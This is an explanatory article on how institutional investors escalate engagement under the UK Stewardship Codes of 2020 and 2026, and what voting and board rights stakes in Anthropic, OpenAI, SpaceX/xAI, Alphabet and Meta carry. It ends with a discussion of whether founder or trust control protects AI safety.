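# Investor escalation and stakes in private or founder-controlled AI labs

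## What investor escalation is and what the codes ask for

Investor escalation means putting stronger pressure on a company after milder pressure has failed. Pension funds, insurers and the firms that manage their money own shares and bonds in thousands of companies, and they sometimes want one of them to change something, such as its board, its pay policy or its controls on a dangerous product. They usually ask in private first. If the company does not act, they can write to its board, vote against its directors, put a resolution to the other shareholders, join forces with other investors, criticise the company in public or go to court. As a last resort, they can refuse to hold its shares or bonds. An escalation ladder is an investor's ordered list of such steps, with the conditions for moving from one to the next.

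Investors developed these escalation steps for ordinary listed companies. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are often private, controlled by a nonprofit, or listed with founders who hold most of the votes. Each of these arrangements weakens or removes some of the steps. Which steps are affected, and how much, depends partly on what they are and how investors have committed to use them.

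### The parties and the steps

An asset owner is the institution whose money is invested, typically a pension fund or an insurer acting on behalf of savers or policyholders. An asset manager is the firm it hires to invest that money. In private markets, where shares do not trade on an exchange, the money often goes through a fund that a general partner runs and limited partners supply with money. The codes often call the company that receives the investment the issuer, because it issues the shares or bonds. A pension contribution can pass through several of these parties before it reaches a company, and the one that wants to apply pressure often does not hold the vote.

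The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British regulator that sets the country's governance and stewardship codes, defined stewardship in *The UK Stewardship Code 2020* (2019) as allocating, managing and overseeing capital responsibly so that clients and beneficiaries gain from it over the long term. Engagement is narrower. *The Influence of the UK Stewardship Code 2020 on practice and reporting*, a study for the FRC by Tilba, Wilson and colleagues, describes it as purposeful dialogue with a specific objective. ShareAction, a British charity that campaigns for responsible investment, uses a stricter definition in *Introducing a standardised framework for escalating engagement with companies* (2023), which excludes earnings calls, roadshows and routine meetings held to gather information. Escalation is a move to stronger pressure after engagement has missed its objective, so an investor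 that never stated an objective, or never set a time for reaching it, cannot tell when to escalate.

Investors can escalate a concern in a few ways. Private dialogue means unpublicised meetings and calls with executives or directors. An investor can also put the concern in a letter to management, the chair or the whole board. At the annual general meeting (AGM), it can vote against directors, the accounts or executive pay. A shareholder resolution is a proposal put on the agenda by an investor rather than the board. In the United States it is usually advisory, so even a majority vote does not bind the board, but in some other countries, including Britain, it can be binding. Joint action, which the codes call "collaborative engagement", means that several investors press the company together. An investor can also make a public statement to reach the press and the other shareholders, or file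 a lawsuit. Exclusion means deciding, before or after investing, not to hold a company or not to buy more of it. Divestment means selling what the investor already holds.

### The 2020 Code

The FRC published its first stewardship code in 2010, after a review of how British banks had been governed before the financial crisis. The version that took effect in 2020 was substantially rewritten and shifted the emphasis from investors' written policies to their actions and the results. Signing is voluntary. By February 2024, according to the FRC's information sheet *About the UK Stewardship Code 2020*, 273 organisations with £43.3 trillion under management had signed, and two fifths of them had their headquarters outside the United Kingdom. The Code places obligations only on its signatories, so a company that ignores a signatory's letter does not breach it.

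Four of its twelve principles for asset owners and managers concern pressure on companies. Under Principle 9, signatories engage with issuers "to maintain or enhance the value of assets". Under Principle 10, they take part, "where necessary", in collaborative engagement. Principle 11 covers escalation: "Signatories, where necessary, escalate stewardship activities to influence issuers." Under Principle 12, they actively exercise their rights and responsibilities, which for listed shares mainly means voting.

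The FRC attached "where necessary" to collaboration and escalation but not to engagement or voting, and it did not define the phrase in the Code. It came closest to explaining it five years later, in its *Feedback statement* (2025) on the Code's successor, where it accepted that not every signatory will need to escalate every year and that results may take several years of sustained engagement. Investors therefore had to judge for themselves whether a given case called for escalation.

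"Apply and explain" has the opposite effect. It required a signatory to apply every principle and explain how it had done so, whereas the earlier Code's "comply or explain" let an investor depart from a principle if it gave its reasons. Together, the two phrases seem to mean that a signatory could not opt out of Principle 11, but could satisfy it in a year when it escalated nothing if it could explain how it decided whether to escalate and why no case had required it.

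Each signatory wrote an annual report, which its governing body had to approve and the FRC then assessed. On escalation, an investor that dealt with companies directly had to explain how it chose issues and set objectives, when and why it had escalated, and how its practice differed between funds, types of asset and countries. An investor that left the work to asset managers could instead explain what it expected of them. Both kinds of investor had to describe the outcomes, and the FRC suggested examples such as whether the company had changed anything, whether the investor had met its objectives, and whether the result had affected a decision to buy, sell or hold. The FRC wanted reports to include failures as well as successes.

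Investors were slow to report on escalation in detail. The law firm Travers Smith, in its *Sustainable business commentary*, noted that the reports in an early FRC review took a very general approach to it. ShareAction later read the stewardship reports of the world's 50 largest asset managers and found that most mentioned escalation but gave too little detail on how they used it, how fast they moved and what it achieved. ShareAction campaigns for more escalation, so it had reason to find the reports wanting, but the regulator made a similar complaint without that motive.

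Another gap was that the Code covered a private stake in an AI lab but gave its holder almost no instruction on what to do about it. The FRC told signatories to use whatever rights and influence they had, however the capital was invested. But it asked for far more on listed shares than on anything else, which it attributed to the "relative maturity" of stewardship in that market. Signatories with listed shares had to disclose their voting policy, the proportion of shares they had voted, their voting records and their reasons for opposing a board. Bondholders had to explain their approach to matters such as amending contract terms and getting access to information. For all other assets, including private shares, the FRC asked only how signatories had exercised their rights "where they have the ability to do so".

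### How one pension body built a ladder

The 2020 Code does not set an order of steps for escalation, and the FRC stated that it did not prescribe a single approach. Investors who wanted a set order had to write their own. One example is the three-level escalation policy of the Pension Protection Fund (PPF), the British public body that pays members of company pension schemes when the employer becomes insolvent. The policy cites Principle 11.

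- **Level One, private.** The PPF organises a private collective engagement or a group letter to management or the board, or votes against management because the engagement has made no progress. Its internal portfolio managers and its specialists in environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters agree the approach between them.
- **Level Two, public with low visibility.** The PPF speaks at an AGM, or organises or joins a collective letter or engagement that is open to press coverage. The chief investment officer must now agree as well.
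- **Level Three, public with high visibility.** The PPF files a shareholder resolution, runs a "vote no" campaign against one or more directors, or leads or supports litigation beyond its standing arrangements for class actions. The investment committee of its board receives notice and can comment before final approval, and the committee's chair takes sufficiently contentious cases to the full board.

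If all this fails, the PPF may conclude that it should not invest in the company. The chief investment officer approves the exclusion. It can cover one asset class or all of them, and can apply to future purchases only. Staff then amend the contracts of the outside managers who invest for the fund.

The levels rank steps by how public they are, with little regard to legal force. Voting against management is a formal right, but it sits on the lowest level beside a private letter, while a public letter, which has no legal effect, sits one level up. An investor without votes can therefore take some of the steps on each of the first two levels. The third level is harder for such an investor, because filing a resolution or suing as a shareholder requires a shareholder's rights. The policy sets no timetable, so the PPF can decide case by case how long a company may stall before the next level begins.

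Other owners delegate the whole process. In *Principle 11*, part of its reporting on 2021, the NatWest Pension Trustee explained that it left escalation in listed shares and credit to EOS at Federated Hermes, a firm that engages with companies on behalf of many clients. It gave the example of Amazon, where EOS co-signed a letter in early 2021 about the company's efforts to impede union organising at a warehouse in Alabama. Amazon replied promptly but added little of substance, so EOS escalated by urging the letter's organiser to demand specifics and by planning a call. Most published escalation ladders put the call before the letter, but EOS regarded the call as the stronger step because a direct conversation usually gets further.

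The same trustee had kept its voting rights in private assets. Managers notified its investment arm when a significant issue went to a shareholder vote, and the investment arm decided how to vote. An unlisted company may therefore give its investors real votes, depending on its share terms and contracts.

### What changed on 1 January 2026

The FRC consulted on a new Code between November 2024 and February 2025 and received 182 written responses. The new Code took effect at the start of 2026 and cut the principles for owners and managers from twelve to six. It merged Principles 9, 10 and 11 into a single Principle 3, on engagement, and moved voting and other rights to Principle 4. The merged principle no longer includes the words "where necessary". The FRC argued that collaboration and escalation are tools of effective stewardship, not ends in themselves.

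Most respondents agreed. The Investment Association (2025), which represents British investment managers, welcomed the single principle as flexible and close to existing practice. Others feared that investors would take the change to mean that the two tools now mattered less. The FRC replied that both remain important and that signatories should continue to report on them, and it placed prompts about escalation under four principles. The worry still has some basis, because a prompt inside a broader principle is easier to skip than the "Escalation" heading that signatories used to have to report under every year.

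The new Code is also broader in another respect, because two of its four prompts lie outside ordinary engagement with companies. Principle 5 covers escalation against an asset manager that fails to meet its client's expectations. Principle 2 covers risks to whole markets. In its *UK Stewardship Code 2026 Guidance* (2025), the FRC lists AI and cyber security among the technological risks that no investor can diversify away, and notes that signatories may wish to escalate engagements about such risks. A pension fund worried that a lab's models could harm the rest of its portfolio can therefore report its pressure on the lab under Principle 2, even if its stake in the lab is small and doing well.

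The FRC also changed the definition of stewardship. The 2020 definition ended with "sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society", which some readers took as separate goals that every signatory had to deliver. The aim is now long-term sustainable value for clients and beneficiaries, and investors consider the economy, the environment and society because beneficiaries' interests depend on them. An investor can still escalate over public harm under the Code, but it will find the case easier to make if it can connect the harm to returns.

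The new guidance is optional. In it the FRC names nine forms that escalation can take:

- writing to the company
- writing to the chair of the board or of a committee
- making a public statement
- taking the matter to a senior executive or board member
- pressing the company jointly with other investors
- opposing the board's proposals in a shareholder vote
- putting forward a shareholder resolution
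- taking the concern to regulators or policymakers
- selling the holding

It adds that these measures are "not inherently escalatory". A letter may be routine correspondence, and a vote against a pay plan may follow automatically from a house policy. A measure counts as escalation because of the intention behind it and a "meaningful increase in intensity or influence". By that test, the EOS call to Amazon qualifies, but an investor that signs a joint letter with no plan to go further has a weak claim to have escalated.

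Private markets get more attention than before. The FRC notes that investors with direct stakes may sit on a company's board and vote, or hold an advisory seat, while limited partners may work through a fund's advisory committee or engage with the general partner. The FRC does not rank these options by strength.

The FRC made 2026 a transition year. Existing signatories that apply under the new Code stay on the list whatever the quality of their first report, and the FRC gives them feedback. They must submit a report on activities and outcomes every year, and a statement of policy and context with their first application and every fourth year after that.

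### Two other ladders, and where they disagree

Two organisations outside government have gone further than the FRC in setting out steps. One is the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a United Nations-supported network of investors. In *A Practical Guide to Active Ownership in Listed Equity* (2018), the PRI suggests next steps if dialogue has not worked "after a certain period of time", beginning with the board and ending with a threat to sell. It warns that the order may vary between jurisdictions.

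ShareAction's version is more elaborate and covers bonds as well as listed shares. It argues that ordinary engagement can become a "tea and biscuits" affair in which nothing happens to a company that does not respond. It wants asset managers to publish their expectations for each sector, with dated milestones, and to say in advance how fast they will escalate when a company misses one. Its illustrative timetable allows three, nine, six and nine months for successive stages, 27 months in all. A manager may skip steps if the matter is urgent, a major incident occurs, or the company has already ignored other investors at the lower levels.

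| Step | PPF | PRI | ShareAction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private approach to the board by one investor | Comes before the ladder | First | Step 1 |
| Private approach with other investors | Level One | Second | Step 2 |
| Public statement or letter | Level Two | Third | Step 2 |
| Vote against management or directors | Level One; Level Three if a public campaign | Fifth and sixth | Step 3, first group |
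| Filing a shareholder resolution | Level Three | Fourth | Step 3, second group |
| Seeking seats on the board | Not listed | Seventh | Step 3, third group |
| Legal action | Level Three | Eighth | Step 3, third group |
| Refusing new shares or bonds | Possible form of exclusion | Not listed | Step 4 |
| Sale or full exclusion | After the levels fail | Ninth, as a threat | Step 5 |

The clearest disagreement is over voting. The PRI lists shareholder resolutions before votes against directors. ShareAction reverses the order. It treats voting against directors, and for other investors' resolutions, as the mildest use of shareholder rights, and filing one's own resolution as an intensified measure. The PPF puts an ordinary vote against management lower still. ShareAction and the PPF may place voting lower partly because it takes less effort. A large manager already votes at thousands of meetings,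 while a resolution has to be drafted, filed and defended. But a vote against a director hurts that director more personally than a resolution does, which may be why the PRI places it later.

The PRI and ShareAction also differ on when investors should use their capital to press a company. The PRI leaves this until the end, as a threat to reduce the holding or sell it. ShareAction adds an earlier stage, in which the investor declines to buy the company's new shares or bonds while keeping those it has, cuts the holding below its normal weight, or removes the company from funds sold as responsible. This stage may matter little to a company that funds itself from trading profits, but one that must keep raising money to grow would face a refusal just when it needs investors to buy.

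The difference in order reflects a disagreement about exit. The PRI holds that divestment alone leaves investors with "no voice". ShareAction answers that a credible threat to sell is a form of influence, that asset managers readily accept having no influence over the companies they choose not to buy, and that an investor can name the conditions on which it would return. They can both be right, because an investor loses more by selling when the company answers its letters than when the company has ignored them for two years. ShareAction's answer depends on the company, or its other investors, caring who owns the shares.

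### What investors do in practice

The best evidence on which steps investors take is a study by Tilba and colleagues, from Durham University, King's College London and the research firm Minerva Analytics. In the summer of 2021 they surveyed 51 asset managers and interviewed representatives of 18 managers and nine asset owners. All the participants had applied to sign the 2020 Code and were awaiting the FRC's decision. The FRC published the results in July 2022.

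All of them had engaged and escalated in some form. The most common tools were letters, votes against management, and collaboration with other investors, and 88% of the managers surveyed had voted against a management recommendation. Some investors backed or filed shareholder resolutions. One small British manager described its own four-level system: a conversation around the AGM, a letter or call, coalition-building, and finally a time-limited period in which the company had to change. About half of the managers interviewed had reservations about collaboration, including the fear that a regulator might treat cooperating shareholders as a single bloc "acting in concert", with extra duties to disclose their combined votes.

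Only six of the 18 managers interviewed had ever divested because an engagement had failed. One small British manager sold automatically if it did not get the change it wanted, and a strategist at a large foreign manager argued that without divestment as a last resort, investors would go on "talking and talking with no outcome". Someone elsewhere in the industry saw a sale as proof that "your stewardship failed along the road". Asset owners sounded more willing to divest, and six of the nine said they would do so to escalate, but they were only stating an intention. Across the sample, investors usually responded to failed engagement by continuing to engage.

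Eighteen interviews are too few to establish a rate for the industry. The participants were volunteers seeking a regulator's approval as good stewards, so they were probably more active than the average investor, and one third may well be too high for managers in general. But the researchers kept the participants anonymous, according to the pensions magazine IPE, which gave them less reason to exaggerate. The ranking of steps, with most activity at the lower and middle steps, is more reliable than any single percentage.

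The study has much less evidence on companies that resemble AI labs. Interviewees mentioned stewardship in private equity but discussed no specific engagement there, and some surveyed managers thought the Code suited private markets poorly. Of the managers surveyed, 65% saw no legal or regulatory barrier to stewardship. Respondents did raise ownership structure as a difficulty, particularly at big technology companies, where investors struggled to get meetings and had some of their proposals ignored. Interviewees found American boards the hardest to reach.

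That complaint points to the conditions the ladder depends on. Its middle rungs work only in a listed company, or at least one that holds meetings open to all its shareholders, publishes accounts they can argue from, and gives them a way to find one another. They also require a vote that the board can lose, or come close enough to losing that it would rather negotiate. Some investors have no vote. Others have one that a founder or a trust will always outweigh, so they can register dissent but cannot threaten any director's seat. The top rung requires shares that the investor can sell when it chooses, at a price it can accept, without the company's permission.

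## Finding out what rights a stake in an AI lab carries

An investor can take only the steps that its stake allows, so it has to find out what rights it has before it plans any pressure. For example, two pension funds may have money in the same lab, one through listed shares and the other through a private fund whose manager bought non-voting stock. The first can vote against a director at the next annual meeting. The second cannot vote at all, and the lab may not know that the second fund has an interest.

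Five questions settle most cases:

1. Which legal entity issued the investment?
2. Which class of share is it, and how many votes does it carry?
3. Who elects each of the directors?
4. What information must the company supply, and to whom?
5. Does the investor hold the stake directly, through a fund or vehicle, or through a listed company that owns part of the lab?

An investor can usually find the rights a stake carries in the company's charter, its shareholder agreements, its prospectus if it has listed and, for an indirect stake, the contract with the fund manager.

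### Working through the questions

An AI lab and the company whose shares an investor can buy often have different names. Google DeepMind has no shares of its own on the market, so investors who want a stake in it buy shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, which earns most of its money from advertising. Elon Musk's lab xAI belongs to SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company. OpenAI consists of a nonprofit foundation, which has no shareholders, and a company that the foundation controls. An investor that confuses these entities may write to a board that cannot act on its letter.

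The class of share matters because many technology companies have multi-class shares, meaning that some shares carry more votes than others, or none. A company with two classes is called "dual-class". *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 41% of all US listings in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Of the 31 technology firms that listed in 2025, 15 were multi-class. An investor may instead hold a convertible note, which makes it a creditor with only the rights in the note until the note turns into stock.

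An investor can't tell how much its votes matter without knowing which directors they elect. In many companies, all the voting shares elect the whole board together, but a charter can reserve some seats for one class of shares. The investor should also check for a controlling holder, meaning a founder, group, trust or foundation that can decide a given vote alone. The independent vote is the vote of all shareholders other than the controlling holder and its allies.

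On any decision, an investor may have no votes, votes that cannot win because a controlling holder will always outweigh them, or votes that can win. This can change from one decision to the next in the same company, so an investor that says "we have a vote" doesn't fully describe its rights. Votes that cannot win are still useful because a listed company has to publish the count, so other people can see how much of the independent vote went against the board.

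A private company owes its investors few documents unless they negotiated for them. Venture investors usually do this through an investors' rights agreement, which gives holders above a certain size information rights, meaning contractual rights to receive accounts, reports or notices. These rights tend to end when the company lists, because it must then publish audited accounts, quarterly reports and a statement before each annual meeting that names the directors and the largest holders. Listing therefore gives small investors more information but may leave large ones with less. Neither information rights nor public disclosure rules normally entitle an investor to a lab's safety test results or incident reports, unless the matter is important enough to the company's finances that securities law requires disclosure.

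An investor that holds its stake indirectly may not be able to use the rights the stake carries. A limited partner in a venture fund has a contract with the fund and no legal relationship with the lab, so the general partner casts any votes. The NatWest trustee had a say in such votes only because it had kept that right. Some investors invest through a special-purpose vehicle, a company created to hold a single investment, and that vehicle may itself own a share of another vehicle. Each layer adds a manager who has to agree before the investor can use its stake to put pressure on the lab.

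Most pension savers are exposed to AI labs through listed companies that own parts of them, such as Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. The investor can vote at Amazon or Microsoft rather than at the lab, and Amazon's directors decide what Amazon does with its stake.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Its ordinary shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the offering closed. The preliminary prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), describes the company's five classes of common stock.

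| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own; one share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
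| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust; one share | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The general vote covers matters put to all shareholders, such as resolutions and the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders would win it by 50.1 to 49.9 even if every Class A holder voted against them. Anthropic cannot dilute that majority by issuing more stock. The company told buyers in the filing that they generally could not affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote".

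The founders' real margin is wider because they also own Class A shares, about 240 million each according to Lichtenberg. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which implies some 18 billion shares at the offer price of $83. About a third of those are Class N shares, which do not vote. On these figures, the founders hold roughly one in seven Class A shares and would have about 57% of the general vote if they all voted the same way. An outside investor would need to account for the founders' Class A shares when calculating how much of the independent vote it has won.

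Seven people own the company that holds the Class F share: chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of four can decide how the company votes, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Ben Mann has been at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021, and a spokesperson said that it was still fair to call Mann a co-founder. But Mann is not a member of the founders' company and has no say over its share, as Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

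Outside holders could decide a general vote under one rule, which applies when a majority of the founders cannot agree. The Class F share then follows the split among Class A holders. If 60% of the Class A votes favour a resolution and 40% oppose it, the founders' share also divides 60 to 40, and the resolution passes. But with seven members, a yes-or-no question always produces at least four on one side unless somebody abstains. A deadlock becomes more likely if the membership falls to an even number, such as six, or if a contested election offers several candidates. For now, an investor that wants to win a general vote would do better to persuade four founders than to wait for a deadlock.

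The founders' control can also lapse. The Class F share disappears once their company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days, and Class A holders would then have the whole general vote. That may be decades away. The founders can also name ranked successors and keep the names confidential, so outside holders cannot know who might later help cast the controlling vote.

#### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

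Winning the general vote would still not win a majority of the board, because that vote fills only three of the seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects the other four, and Class A holders have no vote on those seats, whatever the founders do. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) takes this seat count from the final prospectus and notes that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval.

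*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, sets out Anthropic's original plan for phasing in the trust. The trustees were to start by electing one of five directors, and this would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised enough money. They also gained a right to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business, a form of information right for which the public shareholders have no equivalent.

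The trustees answer to no shareholder. They appoint one another by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board, and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Four of the five places had occupants when the company filed its prospectus:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
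- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The trustees choose directors and give advice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that the company expressly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. If a pension fund asked the trustees to stop the release of a particular model, they could not order it, but the fund could ask them to consider the matter when they next choose directors.

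Founders and employees acting together can also overrule the trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, lists this among its ten main conclusions. The employees' power to do this seems to come from their Class E shares. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to give staff a special class of stock for tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. An investor that regards the trust as its safeguard should check in the charter which decisions the employees' votes cover and how large a majority of those votes the founders need. Employees have salaries and stock at stake, so they are not neutral between founders and trustees, but they are not certain to side with the founders on every question.

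The other shareholders' power to override the trust appears to be new. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the charter in force in early October and found no such provision. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Any means of dissolving the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

The same post shows what private investors gave up in the listing. Before it, holders of voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, and common shareholders elected the two Amodeis. The investors' rights agreement, also unpublished, probably gave the preferred holders' director some further powers. The general vote, which the founders control, now fills all three seats. Early investors in Anthropic can now sell their shares much more easily, but they no longer help elect a director in a vote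 the founders don't control.

#### Amazon, Google and the other non-voting holders

Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest outside shareholders, have no general vote because they hold Class N stock. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company's stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, before the underwriters' extra shares slightly diluted both stakes. The seven companies that bought stock privately alongside the listing, including Google, Microsoft and the chip designer NVIDIA, also hold Class N. The legal exceptions are narrow. Delaware law, for instance, generally gives a non-voting class a vote on a charter change that would damage its special rights.

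Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold part of its stake to pension funds, those funds would have votes that Amazon never had, but the same 49.9% of the vote would be divided among more shares.

Amazon and Google still have influence as suppliers, and much of it comes from their contracts. Zinner describes agreements that govern when Anthropic can draw on financing, which delivery milestones release payments and what happens if rent goes unpaid. No supplier is known to have used these rights to press Anthropic on policy. A pension fund has no such contract, but it owns shares in several of the companies that do. Holding 0.1% of Alphabet gives it an indirect interest of about 0.013% in Anthropic, but it can vote only at Alphabet.

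Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from having a majority of independent directors and fully independent pay and nominating committees. An investor that would normally vote against a nominating committee's chair for lack of independence should first check whether the company has used the exemption, and should expect the founders to decide the vote either way.

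### OpenAI

OpenAI was still private in early December 2026. It had filed confidentially for a listing, which lets a company send its draft prospectus to the regulator before the public sees it. On 4 December, EconoTimes called the listing "potential" and reported that OpenAI had lowered its target private valuation to $1.25 trillion. An investor's rights therefore depend on OpenAI's present charter and the investor's own contracts, but a new set of share classes may replace those rights at short notice.

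OpenAI adopted its present structure in October 2025. It had begun as a nonprofit and later created a subsidiary in which investors could earn profits up to a cap. In the restructuring, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, with ordinary stock and no cap. The nonprofit was renamed OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the company. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so. OpenAI has since sold more shares, which reduces these percentages.

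The Foundation holds special rights to appoint all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time, regardless of how large other investors' stakes are. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft owned slightly more of the company than the Foundation did, yet it could not elect a single director. A venture fund with 1% cannot elect one either, although Microsoft also has its commercial agreements with OpenAI.

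Outside investors in Anthropic can vote on three board seats but are outvoted, while those in OpenAI can't vote on any. The difference is smaller than it sounds because neither group can remove a director, but Anthropic shareholders can at least register their opposition in a public count.

OpenAI also gave undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both officials oversee charities and could have challenged the restructuring. In return for their agreement not to oppose it, OpenAI accepted several conditions:

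- The Foundation keeps its power over the company's board.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model.
- OpenAI gives the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

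These conditions give the attorneys general a role that no outside body has in Anthropic's structure. An investor cannot enforce the undertakings itself, but if it believes OpenAI has broken one, it can tell an attorney general, who has power over the company. That could be worth more than an advisory vote. However, it depends on an elected official's willingness to act and on evidence that investors seldom have.

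The Foundation's independence is also open to doubt, because its board and the company's had nearly the same members when the restructuring closed. The main exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chaired the safety committee. He sat only on the Foundation's board but could attend the company's board meetings as an observer. Directors who serve on both boards are supervising themselves, and a letter to the Foundation about the company's conduct would mostly reach the people responsible for it.

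OpenAI's history shows why reading the documents is not enough. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its clear legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Microsoft had no vote, but it could offer money, computers and jobs, and on that occasion these counted for more than control of the board.

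### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX took over xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in early 2026 and listed its shares later that year. xAI's investors now hold stock in a much larger company that also launches rockets and provides satellite internet. An investor worried about Grok can take the concern only to the SpaceX board, and any vote it casts against a director is also a vote on how that director has overseen the rest of the company.

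Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, holds a majority of the votes through a dual-class share structure. Benzinga noted the structure's effect on his voting power in its coverage of Anthropic's plans. That majority is enough to elect directors in an ordinary board election, and SpaceX has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation to choose any of them instead. As a result, outside shareholders can vote but cannot win if Musk opposes them.

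Musk also has a large economic stake in SpaceX, which distinguishes it from Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cited a report that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic. Musk loses a great deal of money when SpaceX's share price falls, so an argument about financial risk has some force with him, even though a threat to outvote him has none. Anthropic's founders are also wealthy shareholders, but their controlling share has no economic value, and Lichtenberg observed that they would keep their say over it even if they gave away 98% of their stock.

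### Alphabet and Meta

Two companies with frontier labs have been listed for much longer, and their founders control both. Of Alphabet's three main share classes, Class A carries one vote per share, Class B carries ten, and Class C carries none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the Class B stock and together have slightly more than half the votes. Meta has one-vote and ten-vote shares, and its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls about 60% of the votes, according to Benzinga.

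A little algebra shows how small a stake gives control. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *e* of a company's stock, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one vote per share. The founder's fraction of the votes is then

10*e* / (10*e* + 1 − *e*)

which passes one half when *e* exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%. Working backwards from Zuckerberg's 60% gives a stake of about 13%. Non-voting shares lower the threshold further, since they add to the stock without adding to the votes, and this is why an investor in Alphabet should check whether it holds Class A or Class C.

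Under this formula, a founder who sells enough stock loses control. A founder who sold ten-vote shares and went from 13% of the stock to 8% would drop to about 47% of the votes, if the sold shares became one-vote shares. Anthropic's Class F share keeps its 50.1% regardless of how much stock the founders own. An investor waiting for a founder to lose control therefore has a better chance at Meta than at Anthropic.

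Two people control Alphabet, while Meta and SpaceX are each controlled by one. Neither Page nor Brin has a majority of the votes alone, so outside shareholders could decide a vote if the two disagreed. That is unlikely, but it would not require either founder to sell shares.

### Does this control protect safety?

The labs defend these structures by arguing that ordinary shareholders would push a company towards profit when caution would cost it money. In explaining why it created its trust, Anthropic argued that the law on public benefit corporations permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. Shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, so if the board delayed a profitable model because it was dangerous, they could elect directors who would release it. Trustees without a financial interest do not have this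 reason to remove a cautious board.

Founders can make a similar case for themselves. Anthropic described its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", a phrase Wise quoted sceptically. Some evidence also suggests that founder control need not hurt investors. Ritter found that dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while single-class companies trailed by 2.4 points. The voting structure may not have caused the difference, since founders of the most promising companies can demand control because investors are eager to buy, and those companies may have done well anyway.

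But the same votes also defeat investors who want more caution. If Anthropic's founders opposed a resolution asking the company to let outside experts test each model before release, it would fail even if every other shareholder supported it. Large pension funds may sometimes want a slower release than a lab's managers do, because they hold small stakes in many companies and would lose money if the lab's product caused a disaster elsewhere. A structure built on the assumption that shareholders only push for profit leaves these investors with no way to prevail.

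Voting control also does not remove commercial pressure from sources other than shareholders. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion falls due within twelve months. The company has to earn or raise that money whoever elects its board. Mowshowitz read the filing as a statement that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow frontier development on its own. Founders with secure votes can resist a shareholder who demands higher profits next quarter, but they may still hurry because a competitor might overtake them.

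Another objection is that protected guardians of a mission can pursue it badly. The corporate-law scholar Jesse Fried and co-authors call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk" in a paper described by Fortune (2026). When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they announced an end to sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Several US states responded by selling Unilever shares or barring their pension funds from buying more. Unilever later sold the Israeli business to a licensee that continued the sales, so the directors' decision cost shareholders money without achieving its aim.

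Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors, so the comparison is fair, but it works better as a warning about unaccountable trustees than as an argument for giving shareholders control of the board. An ice-cream company's mistakes do limited harm. If a lab's mistakes could be catastrophic, people will disagree about whether it is worse to have trustees who are sometimes foolish or directors whom shareholders can dismiss for being careful. Mowshowitz's more specific doubt is that the trust looks designed for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds in health, security, economics and physics lend that some support, though people without AI expertise can also recognise a reckless director.

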